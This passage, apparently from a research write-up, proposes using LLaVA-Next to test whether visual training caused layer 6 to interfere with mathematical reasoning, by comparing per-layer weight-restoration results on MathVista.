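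LLaVA-Next is the best candidate for such a test, because researchers have already zeroed its attention, restored its original weights and probed its layers. Liu and colleagues' search selected layer 6 as interfering with mathematics. If visual training caused the interference, restoring LLaMA's attention weights at layer 6 should raise mathematical accuracy more than restoring them at neighbouring layers. Chen and colleagues have already measured this on MathVista for every layer, so the comparison would need only their saved results and a heatmap of the same questions.
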